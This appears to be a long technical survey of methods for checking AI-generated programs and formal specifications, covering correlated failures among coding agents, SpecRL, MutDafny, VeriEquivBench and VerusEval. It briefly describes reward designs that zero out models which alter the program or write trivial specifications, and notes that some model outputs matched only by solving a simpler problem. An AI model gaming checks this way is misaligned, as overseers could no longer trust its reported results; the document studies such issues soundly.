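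The methods therefore do not need a postcondition, but they still need something like a precondition. Mokav relies on the example input for information about the input format. When Etemadi and colleagues removed the example and the execution data based on it, Mokav's success rate fell from 81.7% to 26.3%.

Newer systems extract the rules from the task description. In *ExeCRE* (2026), a model writes a schema of the permitted inputs, which might require that the upper end of a range not be below its lower end. Ordinary code then generates inputs from the schema, and the system discards the schema if more than 10% of the runs fail. *Semantic Voting* (2026) has a model list kinds of input, such as an empty list or a sorted list with duplicates, and then fill in concrete values.

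Crashes are hard to interpret because either the input or the program could be at fault. *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (2026) treats any input that crashes the program as invalid, but acknowledges that this may discard valid inputs. The discarded inputs could include those that expose a fault.

Contest problems are easy to fuzz because they usually state their input limits and take numbers or text. Fuzzing works poorly when the inputs are database connections, open files or objects whose parts must be consistent with each other. Programs that use random numbers or the current time can also give different outputs for the same input from one run to the next.

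### Tasks with several right answers

DiffCodeGen assumes that when two implementations of the same description disagree, at least one has a bug. *BACE* (Silva and Perera, 2026) makes the same assumption and keeps both outputs as rival tests until further evidence favours one.

Many tasks do not fit this assumption. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *ambiguous* descriptions, which have an unintended reading, from *inexact* ones, which leave an unimportant choice open. "Find three distinct elements that sum to zero" is ambiguous because "distinct" could refer to the values or to their positions in the list. "Return a positive element of the list" is inexact because any positive element will do. The paper cites an estimate that about 30% of programming-contest problems have no unique correct output.

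One such problem is to replace each question mark in a string with a letter so that the letters of a second string appear in the first in the right order. For "??" and "a", both "aa" and "ab" are correct, as is any other two-letter string that contains an "a". There are 51 such strings, so correct programs can easily disagree and split their votes. Only about 7% of GPT-4o's attempts at this problem were correct, while about 23% shared the most common error, so a majority vote would pick that error.

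Dai and colleagues have the model write a program that lists *every* acceptable answer. They check this list against a second program that works backwards from an answer to the inputs that could have produced it. A candidate passes if its output is on the list. In principle, if two programs disagree on an input but both outputs are on the list, the task permits both. However, the list may be wrong because it comes from a model, and a complete list can be too long to produce.

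In larger software projects, even people often cannot tell which interpretation applies. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) introduced PatchDiff, a tool that generates tests on which an AI system's fix behaves differently from the developers' own. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* that, of 877 fixes that had passed the benchmark's tests, 260 differed from the developers' version. Reviewers examined 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. Even with a reference to compare against, they could not settle two-thirds of these cases, because nobody had decided what the software should do in them.

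### When the search finds nothing

No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs always behave the same, so a search that finds no distinguishing input does not prove them equivalent. Every one of the 1,535 pairs in Mokav's benchmark has a distinguishing input, but for 178 of them, or about 12%, none of the eight configurations that Etemadi and colleagues tried found one. The two division programs were one of those 178 pairs. On positive numbers they agree until the values reach about nine quadrillion, where floating-point arithmetic can no longer represent every whole number.

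A failed search is some evidence that two programs are equivalent. Suppose half of all pairs differ, and the search finds a disagreeing input for 81.7% of those that do, as Mokav did with GPT-3.5. After a failed search, the probability that the pair differs falls from 50% to about 15%. This calculation requires the search's success rate on similar programs, which has to be measured on pairs already known to differ. Mokav's success rate fell with program length, from 96% for the shortest tenth of the pairs to 72% for the longest.

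Even a perfect search would show only that two programs agree, and they may agree because they contain the same mistake.

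## Whether independently written programs fail independently

The value of comparing programs depends on how often separately written ones fail on the same inputs. Engineers studied this question long before language models existed. Some safety-critical systems run several versions of a program and use the majority output. This technique, called N-version programming, works best if the versions fail on different inputs. In some early experiments, researchers assumed that they would, and treated any output that two versions agreed on as correct.

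### The 1986 experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether independently written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a program that checks 15 conditions, many of them geometric, to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 output values differed from that of a trusted "gold" program.

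The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs.

Even independent programs sometimes fail together by chance, so the test compares the observed number of coincident failures with the number that chance would produce. Let *pᵢ* be the share of inputs on which program *i* fails. If failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on a given input is

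P₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

The probability that only program *i* fails is *pᵢ* times the product of (1 − *pⱼ*) over all the other programs. Adding this up over all programs gives P₁, the probability of exactly one failure. On *T* inputs, the expected number of coincident failures is then

μ = *T*(1 − P₀ − P₁)

For two programs that each fail on 1,000 of a million inputs, μ is 1.

If the programs in Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment had failed independently, their individual failure rates predict that two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255 such inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. The difference is about 100 standard deviations (z = 100.51), well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

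### Repeating it with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) replaced the students with AI agents. They ran each of 23 models in one of five agent systems, such as Claude Code or Codex, and had it attempt the original specification once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of these, 27 made no errors on the million inputs, while the worst failed on 10,469.

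If these 48 programs failed independently, the expected number of coincident failures would be 115.36, but Ron and colleagues observed 429 (z = 29.20). This comparison understates how closely the failures match, because the worst program fails so often that it accounts for about 85 of the expected coincidences. Among the 13 Pascal programs, 2.7 coincidences would be expected under independence, and there were 419. There were also 419 among the Python programs and 419 among the Rust programs.

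Changing the agent system or the language helped only a little. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs in:

- 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent system (65%)
- 87 of 158 pairs from different agent systems (55%)
- 81 of 146 pairs in different languages (55%)

If two programs each fail identically to a third, they also fail identically to each other. The pair counts therefore imply that 16 of the 21 faulty programs failed on exactly the same inputs, evidently the 419 that recur in every language.

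### The mistakes the programs shared

Most of the failures came from conditions 9 and 14, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method uses the smallest circle that encloses the points. Many agents instead used the circumcircle, which passes through all three points and can be much larger. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5 and the circumcircle has a radius of 13. A program that uses the circumcircle would wrongly report that these points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6.

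Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle mistake seems to come from difficulty, since the condition has only one sensible reading and the agents got the geometry wrong. Conditions 3 and 10, which concern angles, are ambiguous. A program can measure the angle in two ways that are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers near the threshold, because the specification requires comparisons with limited precision.

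The students' shared mistakes were also mathematical errors. For example, three points lie on a line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked only one of these angles. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults came from ambiguity in the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. They wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the programs also often caused failures on the same inputs.

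One explanation, which Eckhardt and Lee proposed in 1985, is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Suppose every program has a 20% chance of failing on each input in the harder half and never fails on the rest. Each program then fails on an average of 10% of inputs, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 1%. They would actually fail together on 2%, even if their programmers had nothing in common.

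### What voting and comparison still achieve

Extra programs can still help when failures are correlated. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from their 48 programs and took a majority vote in each. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for triples. About 68% of triples (11,844) never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The worst triple failed on 419 inputs, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program.

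So voting removed the errors unique to the worst program but not those caused by the shared fault, because two programs with the same fault outvote a third without it. Voting reduced the average failure rate threefold for the agents' programs. For the students' programs, Knight and Leveson reported a reduction of about 18-fold, from 0.0007 for single programs to 0.00004 for votes of three.

Looking for disagreements can expose a fault if just one program lacks it, whereas voting needs a correct majority. About 22% of the triples contain exactly two of the 16 programs that failed identically. In those triples, the vote is wrong on the 419 inputs, but the third program usually disagrees, and investigating the disagreement could reveal the fault. Only about 3% of triples consist entirely of these 16 programs. A system that votes and discards the minority output therefore loses useful evidence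 of faults.

Both experiments needed a reference to count failures. Ron and colleagues wrote a reference program in Python and checked it with 82 unit tests. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that they would have missed any fault that all 27 programs shared with the gold program. Without a reference, people can count disagreements but not shared failures, so they cannot tell how strongly an agreement supports the shared answer.

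### Other tasks and other models

Results from one specification may not hold for others. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 contest problems in five languages. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of program pairs shared significantly more failures than they would if they failed independently. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, 71.8% did.

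Majority votes of five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Mixing languages helped less than mixing models, and varying the prompt hardly helped. Even the best pairing of models (0.97) was less reliable than the best single model (0.98).

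Different failures can also have the same cause. For one problem, Nogueira and colleagues found 16 different failure patterns among 34 faulty programs, most of which relied on the same flawed shortcut. Comparing programs can therefore still reveal a mistake they share, since they may disagree on some inputs.

Programs from very different sources may do better. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, paired programs that people had written before language models became common with programs by 14 models. They counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed on the same input, which is also when a comparison can miss an error. One of their three problems asks whether *n*! is divisible by *m*. For programs with an average failure rate of 1 in 100,000, pairing cut the rate by these factors:

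| Pair | Reduction in failure rate |
|---|---|
| Two model-written programs | 119-fold |
| Two human-written programs | 212-fold |
| One of each | 407-fold |

On another problem, some mixed pools failed together less often than they would if failures were independent. This suggests that models and people find somewhat different inputs difficult, although estimates at such low failure rates are unstable. The method also requires people to write programs.

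Models share errors outside programming too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Choosing models from different companies may not make their errors much more independent. On estimation questions, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 between different models' errors, using measures that limit the effect of extreme values. Errors were not distinguishably more correlated between models from the same family than between other models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that model judges, which are language models that grade outputs, shared about as many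 errors when they came from different providers as when they came from the same one.

### Writing a specification in two languages

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, tried to make a model's errors differ by changing the language it writes in. One of their tasks asks for the largest index at which a list element is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such index. A model wrote 30 formal specifications. The most common version, which appeared 8 times, also allowed −1 when such an index exists, and only 5 of the 30 were correct. Choosing the most common version would therefore have given a specification that was too weak.

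Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes ten draft specifications for the task.
2. An algorithm cuts the drafts into fragments and uses them as the vocabulary of two small formal languages. Both can express every draft, but the same draft has a different structure in each, so word-for-word translation is impossible.
3. The model writes ten new specifications in each language.
4. The system accepts a specification only if an automatic solver proves it equivalent to one in the other language.

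The name "contrapuntal" comes from counterpoint, in which independent melodies fit together.

Dai and colleagues scored accepted specifications against reference outputs and against wrong outputs from faulty programs. With the strongest model setting on HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks, an average of 76% of the accepted specifications per task were correct, compared with 51% when they chose the most common formula. On the harder LiveCodeBench, the figures were 63% and 33%.

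The tradeoff was that the method covered fewer tasks. Across all model settings, it accepted a specification for 30% of HumanEval+ tasks and 9% of LiveCodeBench tasks, while choosing the most common formula gave an answer for 73% and 49%. Many of the method's abstentions were justified, because the drafts included a correct specification for only 39% and 13% of tasks.

The errors became only somewhat less alike. When two specifications in the ordinary language were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time on HumanEval+ and 10.1% on LiveCodeBench. For pairs with one specification in each of the two new languages, the rates fell to 21.9% and 5.7%. Some of the improvement in accuracy therefore probably comes from accepting fewer specifications.

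The model interpreted one task differently in the two languages. The task asks whether a word or any of its rotations occurs in another word, but does not say what to return when the word to be rotated is empty. In one language, 8 of 10 specifications required "false" for this case. In the other, all 10 required "true", which was the benchmark's answer. Looking at either language alone would have made the answer seem settled. Dai and colleagues point out that such a disagreement can reveal plausible alternatives, but not which one the user meant.

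### Agreement when the task is ambiguous

Suppose a request has two readings, users are equally likely to mean either, and a model picks the first reading 90% of the time. Two of its programs, both free of bugs, will follow the same reading in 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²). When they agree, they match what the user meant only half the time, which is no better than a single program. They agree often because the model usually picks the same reading, so their agreement doesn't show which reading the user meant.

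Models often settle on one reading of an ambiguous task. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) rewrote programming tasks so that each had at least two plausible readings, and had several older models write five programs for each version. On tasks from HumanEval, the share of GPT-4's program pairs with different test results rose from 14% for the original wording to 28% for the ambiguous one. For DeepSeek-V3 it rose from 7% to 17%. Ambiguity increased disagreement, but 72% of GPT-4's pairs and 83% of DeepSeek-V3's still had identical test results. The study compared only which tests each program passed, so some of these programs may have differed in ways the tests missed.

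Different models can share a convention as well. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 science questions and on none of 530 mathematics questions. In one of the six, all four calculated the right quantity, a chemical's heat of formation, but gave it per mole, while the answer key required it per gram.

Nogueira and colleagues used contest problems with precise statements and a single correct behaviour, which they describe as a best case for independence. Agreement between programs is weaker evidence when requests are vaguer, which is also when a valid output is most likely to answer the wrong question.

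## Measuring a specification against its own program

When a model writes a specification for a program that already exists, the program can serve as the missing reference. Evaluators can run it to see what it returns, and a verifier can analyze its code. The ideal specification would then accept the program's outputs and no others. Ordinary verification does not show whether a specification excludes other outputs. SpecRL tests this by changing the program's outputs, MutDafny by changing its code, and VeriEquivBench by trying to prove that the specification permits no other output.

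### Changing the outputs

SpecRL, a training method that Huang and colleagues developed for Dafny, applies to deterministic programs, which always return the same output for the same input. A language model proposes inputs, SpecRL runs the program on them, and the model then suggests wrong outputs that a loose specification might accept. The program can never produce these outputs for those inputs, so a specification that accepts one is too weak for the program. The specification's score is the share of wrong outputs it rejects.

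In their running example, the program returns the largest element of a list, or −1 if the list is empty. Both of these specifications pass the verifier:

- **Weak:** The list must have at least one element. The result is at least as large as every element.
- **Stronger:** Any list is allowed. The result is at least as large as every element and, if the list is not empty, occurs in it.

| Input | Program's output | Altered output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
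|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 (the sum) | Accepts | Rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | Accepts | Rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Empty list | −1 | 99 | Accepts | Accepts |
| **Score** | | | **1/4** | **3/4** |

The weak specification accepts 99 because its precondition excludes the empty list, so it doesn't restrict the output for that input. The stronger one covers the empty list but still accepts 99, because any number is "at least as large as every element" of a list with no elements. Also requiring a result of −1 for an empty list would raise the score to 4/4.

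The last row also shows the effect of using the program, rather than the user, as the standard. The opening section's precondition excluded empty lists on purpose, because they have no largest element. SpecRL counts this exclusion as a gap, because the program returns −1 for an empty list. That is useful if other code relies on the −1. If the −1 is an accident, a specification that guarantees it still scores higher than one that excludes empty lists.

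A specification that rejects every altered pair may be accurate, or the tests may be too easy. SpecRL therefore strengthens its tests before training starts. It gives a second model the current tests, their results and the specification that came with the program, and prompts it to identify wrong behaviours that could still go undetected. If the model identifies any, SpecRL adds them to its prompts and generates new inputs and outputs. It repeats this until the model rates the tests adequate. At this stage, a test is good if the existing specification wrongly accepts it, since a test that every specification rejects cannot separate weak specifications from strong ones.

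This process produced 58,256 tests for 5,002 programs, about 12 each, and cost roughly $250. A dozen tests can still miss a lot, and the model that searches for gaps also determines when the search ends. The choice of tests can matter a great deal. When *VeriScale* (2026) added harder tests to an existing benchmark, GPT-5.5's score for writing specifications fell from 68.78 to 44.44.

SpecRL also needs an executable specification and a method that can run separately from the rest of the code. The pipeline could build tests for only 4,663 of the 15,906 verified programs in its main source of training data. Encoding the tests as proof tasks would remove the need for an executable specification, but in a trial on ten programs this took eight times as long.

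### Training on the rejected share

During training, a model receives a program without its annotations and writes new ones. It earns 0.05 points if SpecRL can extract Dafny code from the answer, 0.15 more if the code compiles, 0.30 more if it verifies, and up to 0.50 more in proportion to how many altered pairs its specification rejects. An answer that fails one stage gets no points for later stages. The reward is zero if the model changes the program, assumes what it should prove, or writes a trivial specification such as "true".

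Huang and colleagues compared this with two alternatives that started from the same fine-tuned models. One had no further training. The other used a reward in the style of *Re:Form*, which gave the last 0.50 points only if the new specification was provably at least as strong as an existing one. These are the results for the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, on 232 contest programs outside the training data, with eight attempts per program:

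| Training | Verified | Altered pairs rejected | At least as strong as the existing specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 11.2% | 21.4% | 6.5% |
| *Re:Form*-style reward | 14.2% | 20.0% | 7.8% |
| SpecRL | 16.8% | 27.0% | 9.1% |

The paper's main gains over fine-tuning, 50% in verification and 26% in rejected pairs, are relative. SpecRL verified 39 programs, compared with 26 for fine-tuning. The last column is the most independent test because SpecRL did not train for it. On that test, SpecRL beat the *Re:Form*-style reward by 21 programs to 18. Its lead was wider with a single attempt per program, at 5.9% to 3.0%.

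The middle column can mislead because it includes specifications that failed verification. A specification that accepts nothing rejects every altered pair, so rejecting wrong outputs is informative only if the specification still accepts the right ones. When Huang and colleagues removed the verification reward for a smaller model, the share of altered pairs rejected in single attempts rose from 22.2% to 29.4%, but the verification rate fell below that of the fine-tuned model.

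One method in the case study, which searches a list for an item with a given name and reports whether it found one, shows what the program adds to an existing specification. The existing specification required a matching item to exist if the method reports success. It did not restrict reports of failure, and it rejected 2 of 8 altered pairs. The *Re:Form*-style model added that the method must report success if the *first* item matches, which raised the score to 5 of 8. This was already stronger than the existing specification, so it earned full marks and further improvement would have earned nothing more. SpecRL's model reached 8 of 8 by requiring success exactly when at least one item matches.

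### Changing the code

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) changes the program and keeps the specification fixed. It makes *mutants*, copies of the program with one small deliberate change each, and uses Dafny to try to verify each one against the specification. If Dafny rejects a mutant, the specification has detected the change. A mutant that verifies, or "survives", may behave in a way that the specification should exclude.

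Suppose a mutant of the list-maximum program adds 1 to its result, so that it returns 6 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5]. This mutant survives if the specification requires only a result at least as large as every element, but not if the result must also be in the list. Another mutant replaces "if this element is at least as large as the current maximum, store it" with "if this element is larger, store it". Storing an equal number changes nothing, so this mutant always returns the same output as the original. No specification of the outputs could reject it without rejecting the original too. Such *equivalent* mutants are the main practical problem with the method.

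MutDafny makes 40 kinds of change to programs. Amaral and colleagues adapted 30 from tools for other languages and derived 10 from corrections that programmers had made to public Dafny code. They applied these changes to 794 programs, most of them from *DafnyBench* (2024), a public collection, and the rest from an Amazon encryption library and a model of the Ethereum virtual machine. Of the 118,458 mutants, 76,517 failed verification and 30,459 survived. Most of the others were not valid programs. On average, a program's specification caught 82% of the mutants that gave a clear result.

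That average probably overstates how informative the specifications are. Dafny programs contain loop invariants, which are facts that must hold on every pass through a loop and that help the prover establish the postcondition. A mutant that breaks an invariant fails verification even if the postcondition is just "true", which any output satisfies. The score therefore reflects all of a program's annotations, but code that calls a method can rely only on the method's specification.

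To find out what the survivors meant, Amaral and colleagues examined 284 of them by hand, covering 24 randomly chosen programs:

| Finding | Mutants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed a weak specification | 77 | 27% |
| Equivalent to the original program | 157 | 55% |
| Unclear | 50 | 18% |

The 77 informative mutants exposed just five weak specifications, and strengthening these caught all 77. One specification, for a method that inserts a value into a search tree, required the result to be a valid search tree but didn't require it to contain the new value. Another, for a method that sums two numbers' common divisors, required only that no common divisor exceed the sum. The other three accepted an empty list for every input, the same gap as in the common-elements example in the opening section. Other researchers had already reported three of the five.

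The inspection took one person eight hours. At that rate, inspecting the 11,035 survivors in methods with postconditions would take about 310 hours. Amaral and colleagues suggest checking new code in small batches and plan to look for ways to discard equivalent mutants automatically. A search for distinguishing inputs could confirm that some survivors are not equivalent, but a person would still have to judge their outputs.

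An earlier tool, IronSpec, changes the specification instead of the program. If the program still verifies after IronSpec strengthens its specification, the original may have been weaker than necessary. Testing 14 Dafny methods this way exposed two faults.

### Proving that only one output is possible

Tests and mutants check only a sample of the wrong behaviours that a specification might allow. In *VeriEquivBench*, Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026) try to rule out all of them with a proof. Their *equivalence score* requires Dafny to prove both that the program meets the specification and that the specification determines the program's output.

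They illustrate the second part with a method that returns the larger of two whole numbers, *a* and *b*. Its postcondition says only that the result is at least *a*. The check works as follows:

1. Let *m* be any whole number.
2. Assume that *m* meets the postcondition, so *m* ≥ *a*.
3. Call the method on *a* and *b*, and name its result *v*.
4. Ask Dafny to prove that *v* = *m*.

The proof fails because, when *a* is 3 and *b* is 5, the method returns 5 but *m* could be 3 or 100. If the postcondition also required the result to be at least *b* and to equal one of the two numbers, only 5 would qualify for these inputs, and the proof could succeed for every pair of inputs.

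Dafny checks the call using only the method's specification, so the only fact it can use about *v* in step 4 is that *v* also meets the postcondition. The check therefore effectively tests whether any two outputs that meet the specification must be equal. If they must, and the program meets the specification, then the program's output is the only one the specification permits.

The check also assumes the precondition, so a specification can pass even if it excludes nearly every input. For example, a specification that requires *a* = *b* and guarantees that the result is *a* would pass in both directions. SpecRL would penalise this specification if SpecRL's tests included unequal numbers.

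Zeng and colleagues say that the score never accepts a program and specification that do not match. It can reject pairs that do match, because the automatic prover may not find a proof. In one of their examples, a precondition required every number in a list of queries to be a valid position. Dafny could use this precondition when it was written in terms of the list's indices but not in terms of its members, although the two versions mean the same thing.

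### How specifications and models score

VeriEquivBench contains 2,389 problems, 2,174 from the programming site LeetCode and 215 that Claude 4 Sonnet composed from lists of topics. Claude also wrote detailed specifications from the problem descriptions. Only 7.14% of the specifications for LeetCode problems and 7.87% of those for the composed problems passed. Many failures came from missing proof steps, so these figures are closer to a lower bound on the share of good specifications than to an estimate.

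Models did even worse when they had to write the program, specification and proof together. Zeng and colleagues tested three 2025 models (Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), giving each four attempts at the newly composed problems. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote syntactically correct Dafny for 73.79% of them, but none of its solutions passed the full evaluation. GPT-5's programs and specifications matched most often, at 2.65%, but many of these matched only because the program solved a simpler problem than the one requested.

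Later models are much better at parts of this work, though the available results use other benchmarks and criteria. On a 300-problem subset of *VeriContest*, GPT-5.5 wrote acceptable specifications for 57% of problems but completed the whole task, from description to verified program, for only 6.3%. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) reports proofs and full successes separately for 164 easier tasks. With GPT-5.4, its system obtained proofs for 57.9% of tasks and full successes for 44.5%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it obtained proofs for 75.6% but full successes for only 47.0%, so most of the extra proofs did not lead to full successes.

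Progress is clearer when the specification is given. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) gave models 250 contest problems with formal specifications. GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% in a single attempt, and an agent that repeatedly corrected its code using the verifier's messages solved 56.4%. Of 127 verified solutions to easy and medium problems, only 38 passed the contest's tests. The other 89 all failed by running out of time or memory, not because of a wrong answer. Compiling Dafny to Python slowed them down, but the specifications also set no limits on running time, and would not have done so even with a perfect equivalence score.

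### Errors in specifications by experts

Zeng and colleagues also applied their check to specifications that people already treated as references, the expert-written specifications for 50 programs in the DafnySynthesis collection. The developers of Clover, an earlier system for generating and checking verified code, had reported that 10% of these specifications were wrong. Zeng and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in another 18%, bringing the total to 14 of 50.

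The code in their appendix suggests that these 14 cases differ a lot in severity. Six of the postconditions are so weak that a program could satisfy them while ignoring its input:

| Task | A constant answer that always meets the postcondition |
|---|---|
| Is this array sorted? | Yes |
| Is this number a perfect square? | No |
| Which elements occur in only one of two arrays? | None |
| Where does this value first occur? | Position −2 |
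| Where does this value last occur? | Position −1, meaning "absent" |
| Does this list occur inside that one? | Anything |

In another six cases, the problem is less serious or may not exist. For example, two specifications failed because they did not require an array to keep its length, but a Dafny array cannot change length. One did not specify the order in which to return the even numbers in an array, and another did not specify which position to report if an array has no odd number. The last two of the 14 programs failed ordinary verification because of an error or a timeout, so the check could not assess their specifications.

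At least 12% of the references were therefore badly wrong, and 28% is better read as the share that the check or an earlier review flagged. Across whole collections, the share that earned the equivalence score was 76.22% in DafnySynthesis, 61.29% in CloverBench and 43.09% in DafnyBench. Some of the failures may come from the prover, or from choices that the specification left open on purpose, rather than from errors in the specification. Even so, a specification that experts wrote and a verifier accepted is not automatically a trustworthy reference.

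### When the program is wrong

The last task in the table shows the main weakness of all three methods. The program is supposed to report whether one list occurs inside another. In the version Zeng and colleagues print, the last line sets the result to "no", so the program always returns "no". The expert's postcondition was vacuous, and the verifier accepted the program.

Suppose a model writes a new specification saying that this program's result is always "no". Every altered output in SpecRL's tests is "yes", so the specification rejects them all. Mutants that answer "yes" fail verification. The specification permits exactly one output, so it also meets both conditions for the equivalence score. All three methods therefore give their best result to a specification that accurately describes a bug.

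The correct specification, that the answer is "yes" exactly when the list occurs, would score lower because the program does not meet it. Under SpecRL's reward, it would earn 0.20 points for being valid code, while the description of the bug could earn the full 1.00. A person who saw the failed verification might find the bug, but training would favor the specification that describes the bug. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their measure as relative to the program.

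How much this matters depends on where the program comes from. If people have used it for years, its behaviour is decent evidence of what they want. If a model has just written both the program and the specification, their agreement shows only that they are consistent. For example, one VeriEquivBench task is to count the distinct ways to arrange *n* players in a tournament bracket. The model wrote a program that returns 2 to the power of *n* − 1, which is the number of ways the matches could turn out in a fixed bracket. Its specification required the same number, so the two matched perfectly but solved a different problem. The program also passed 85% of the tests that a model had written for the task.

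A specification can also fit well but be uninformative because it closely repeats the program's own code, as two in *DafnyBench* do. Such a specification scores well because it excludes every output except the program's, but it gives a reader little help in judging whether the code does the right thing.

### When several outputs are right

A program returns one output even if the task allows several. Suppose the task is to return any positive element of a list, and the program returns the first. For [4, −2, 7], the program returns 4. SpecRL could use 7 as an altered output, and the correct specification would score lower for accepting it. VeriEquivBench would reject that specification because it permits both 4 and 7. To pass, the specification would have to require the first positive element, even though the task allows any of them.

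Zeng and colleagues changed one of the expert references in this way. The method looks for the first odd number in an array and returns a position and whether it found one. The original specification did not restrict the position when the search failed. They added that it must equal the array's length, because that is what the program returns, and the specification then passed. Anyone who later rewrites the method must preserve this detail, whether or not it matters to users.

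Tasks with several right outputs are common (see the section on distinguishing inputs). MutDafny handles them somewhat better, because a surviving mutant that returns another acceptable answer takes up some of a reviewer's time but does not automatically lower a training reward. *Verus-SpecGym* avoids the problem by labelling outputs as right or wrong according to the problem statement instead of a single program, but someone has to supply those labels.

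### Translating the specification back into English

A specification can match its program even when neither matches the request, so Zeng and colleagues add a second step, taken from Clover. One model, Grok 4, translates the specification into an English problem description without seeing the original request. Another, Claude 4, compares this description with the original request and scores their equivalence from 0 to 100. In the experiments, Claude replaces the user, who would normally read the translation and decide whether it matches what they meant.

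The translator is instructed to imagine the simplest program that would meet the specification, then describe the problem that program solves. In one task, the program had to check whether a visitor's route through a museum used real connections between rooms and passed certain checkpoints in order, but the specification required only that the result be one of four permitted messages. Grok described a placeholder that approves every route, so even a reader who could not interpret the formal specification could easily see its weakness.

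The method can also catch a partial omission. In a harder version of the museum task, Zeng and colleagues removed the conditions about connections between rooms from a detailed specification. The translation stated that the program ignores connections, and Claude gave it 30 out of 100. In the tournament example, the translation described counting match results in a fixed bracket, which a user could recognise as the wrong task.

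The evidence that a model can replace the user is weaker. Claude gave the tournament translation 5 out of 100, but the explanation printed with that score is about revenue from ski resorts. The explanation for the first museum example, which scored 0, compares the museum with a problem about mountain elevations. These mismatches may be errors in assembling the paper, but the printed explanations do not show that Claude compared the right pair of descriptions.

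Zeng and colleagues also tested the procedure on specifications that had already passed their filters, and 82.98% of the translations succeeded. If those specifications were all correct, the procedure would wrongly reject about one in six. The test provides little evidence of how often the procedure accepts a wrong specification, which matters more here. Claude wrote the specifications and also judged the translations, so the result depends on how it interpreted the tasks. Zeng and colleagues criticise Clover's model-based judgments for high error rates.

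A translator can also inadvertently repair a specification by describing what its names suggest instead of what its postcondition requires. The museum specification still had the method name "ValidateMuseumPath", which a less careful translator could have relied on. Replacing informative names with neutral ones before translation would reduce this risk.

An English translation of a specification can hide the ambiguity it should expose. Suppose the user in the opening section, who asked to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], wants [1, 2, 3, 4], but the specification requires [1, 3, 4]. If the translation is "returns the list without duplicates", it matches the wording of the request and the error goes unnoticed. If it is "keeps only the numbers that occur exactly once", the user can spot the mistake. Including the output for a sample list would make the difference hard to miss, and it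 would not require a trusted specification or a user who can read one.

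## How much each check catches on the same specifications

Each method described so far used its own programs and scores, so it is hard to tell which check catches more. Two 2026 benchmarks, VerusEval and Verus-SpecGym, apply several checks to the same model-written specifications and compare the simpler checks with stronger evidence.

For VerusEval, Wang and colleagues used 762 programming tasks, each with a reference program and a reference specification. They ran 18 combinations of generation system, model and prompt on every task, producing 13,716 files. Each file contains a program, a generated specification and proof steps for the Verus verifier. Verus accepted 7,134 files, and the analysis covers the 7,081 of these that contained the required function.

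### Three checks in VerusEval

The vacuity check looks only at the generated specification. Verus tries to prove two statements about it:

- The precondition is equivalent to *false*, so it permits no input.
- The postcondition is equivalent to *true*, so it permits every output.

Either proof shows that the specification is vacuous. An impossible precondition can be less obvious than a plain "false", such as one that requires *n* to be both above 5 and below 3.

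The second check tests whether a specification accepts 4,716 correct input–output pairs and rejects 4,028 pairs with a wrong output and 2,897 invalid inputs. A model and some simple rules generated these cases, but the reference program and specification determined their labels.

The third check logically compares a specification with the reference. Verus tries to prove that the two preconditions imply each other and that the two postconditions do too. If all four proofs succeed, the specifications are equivalent.

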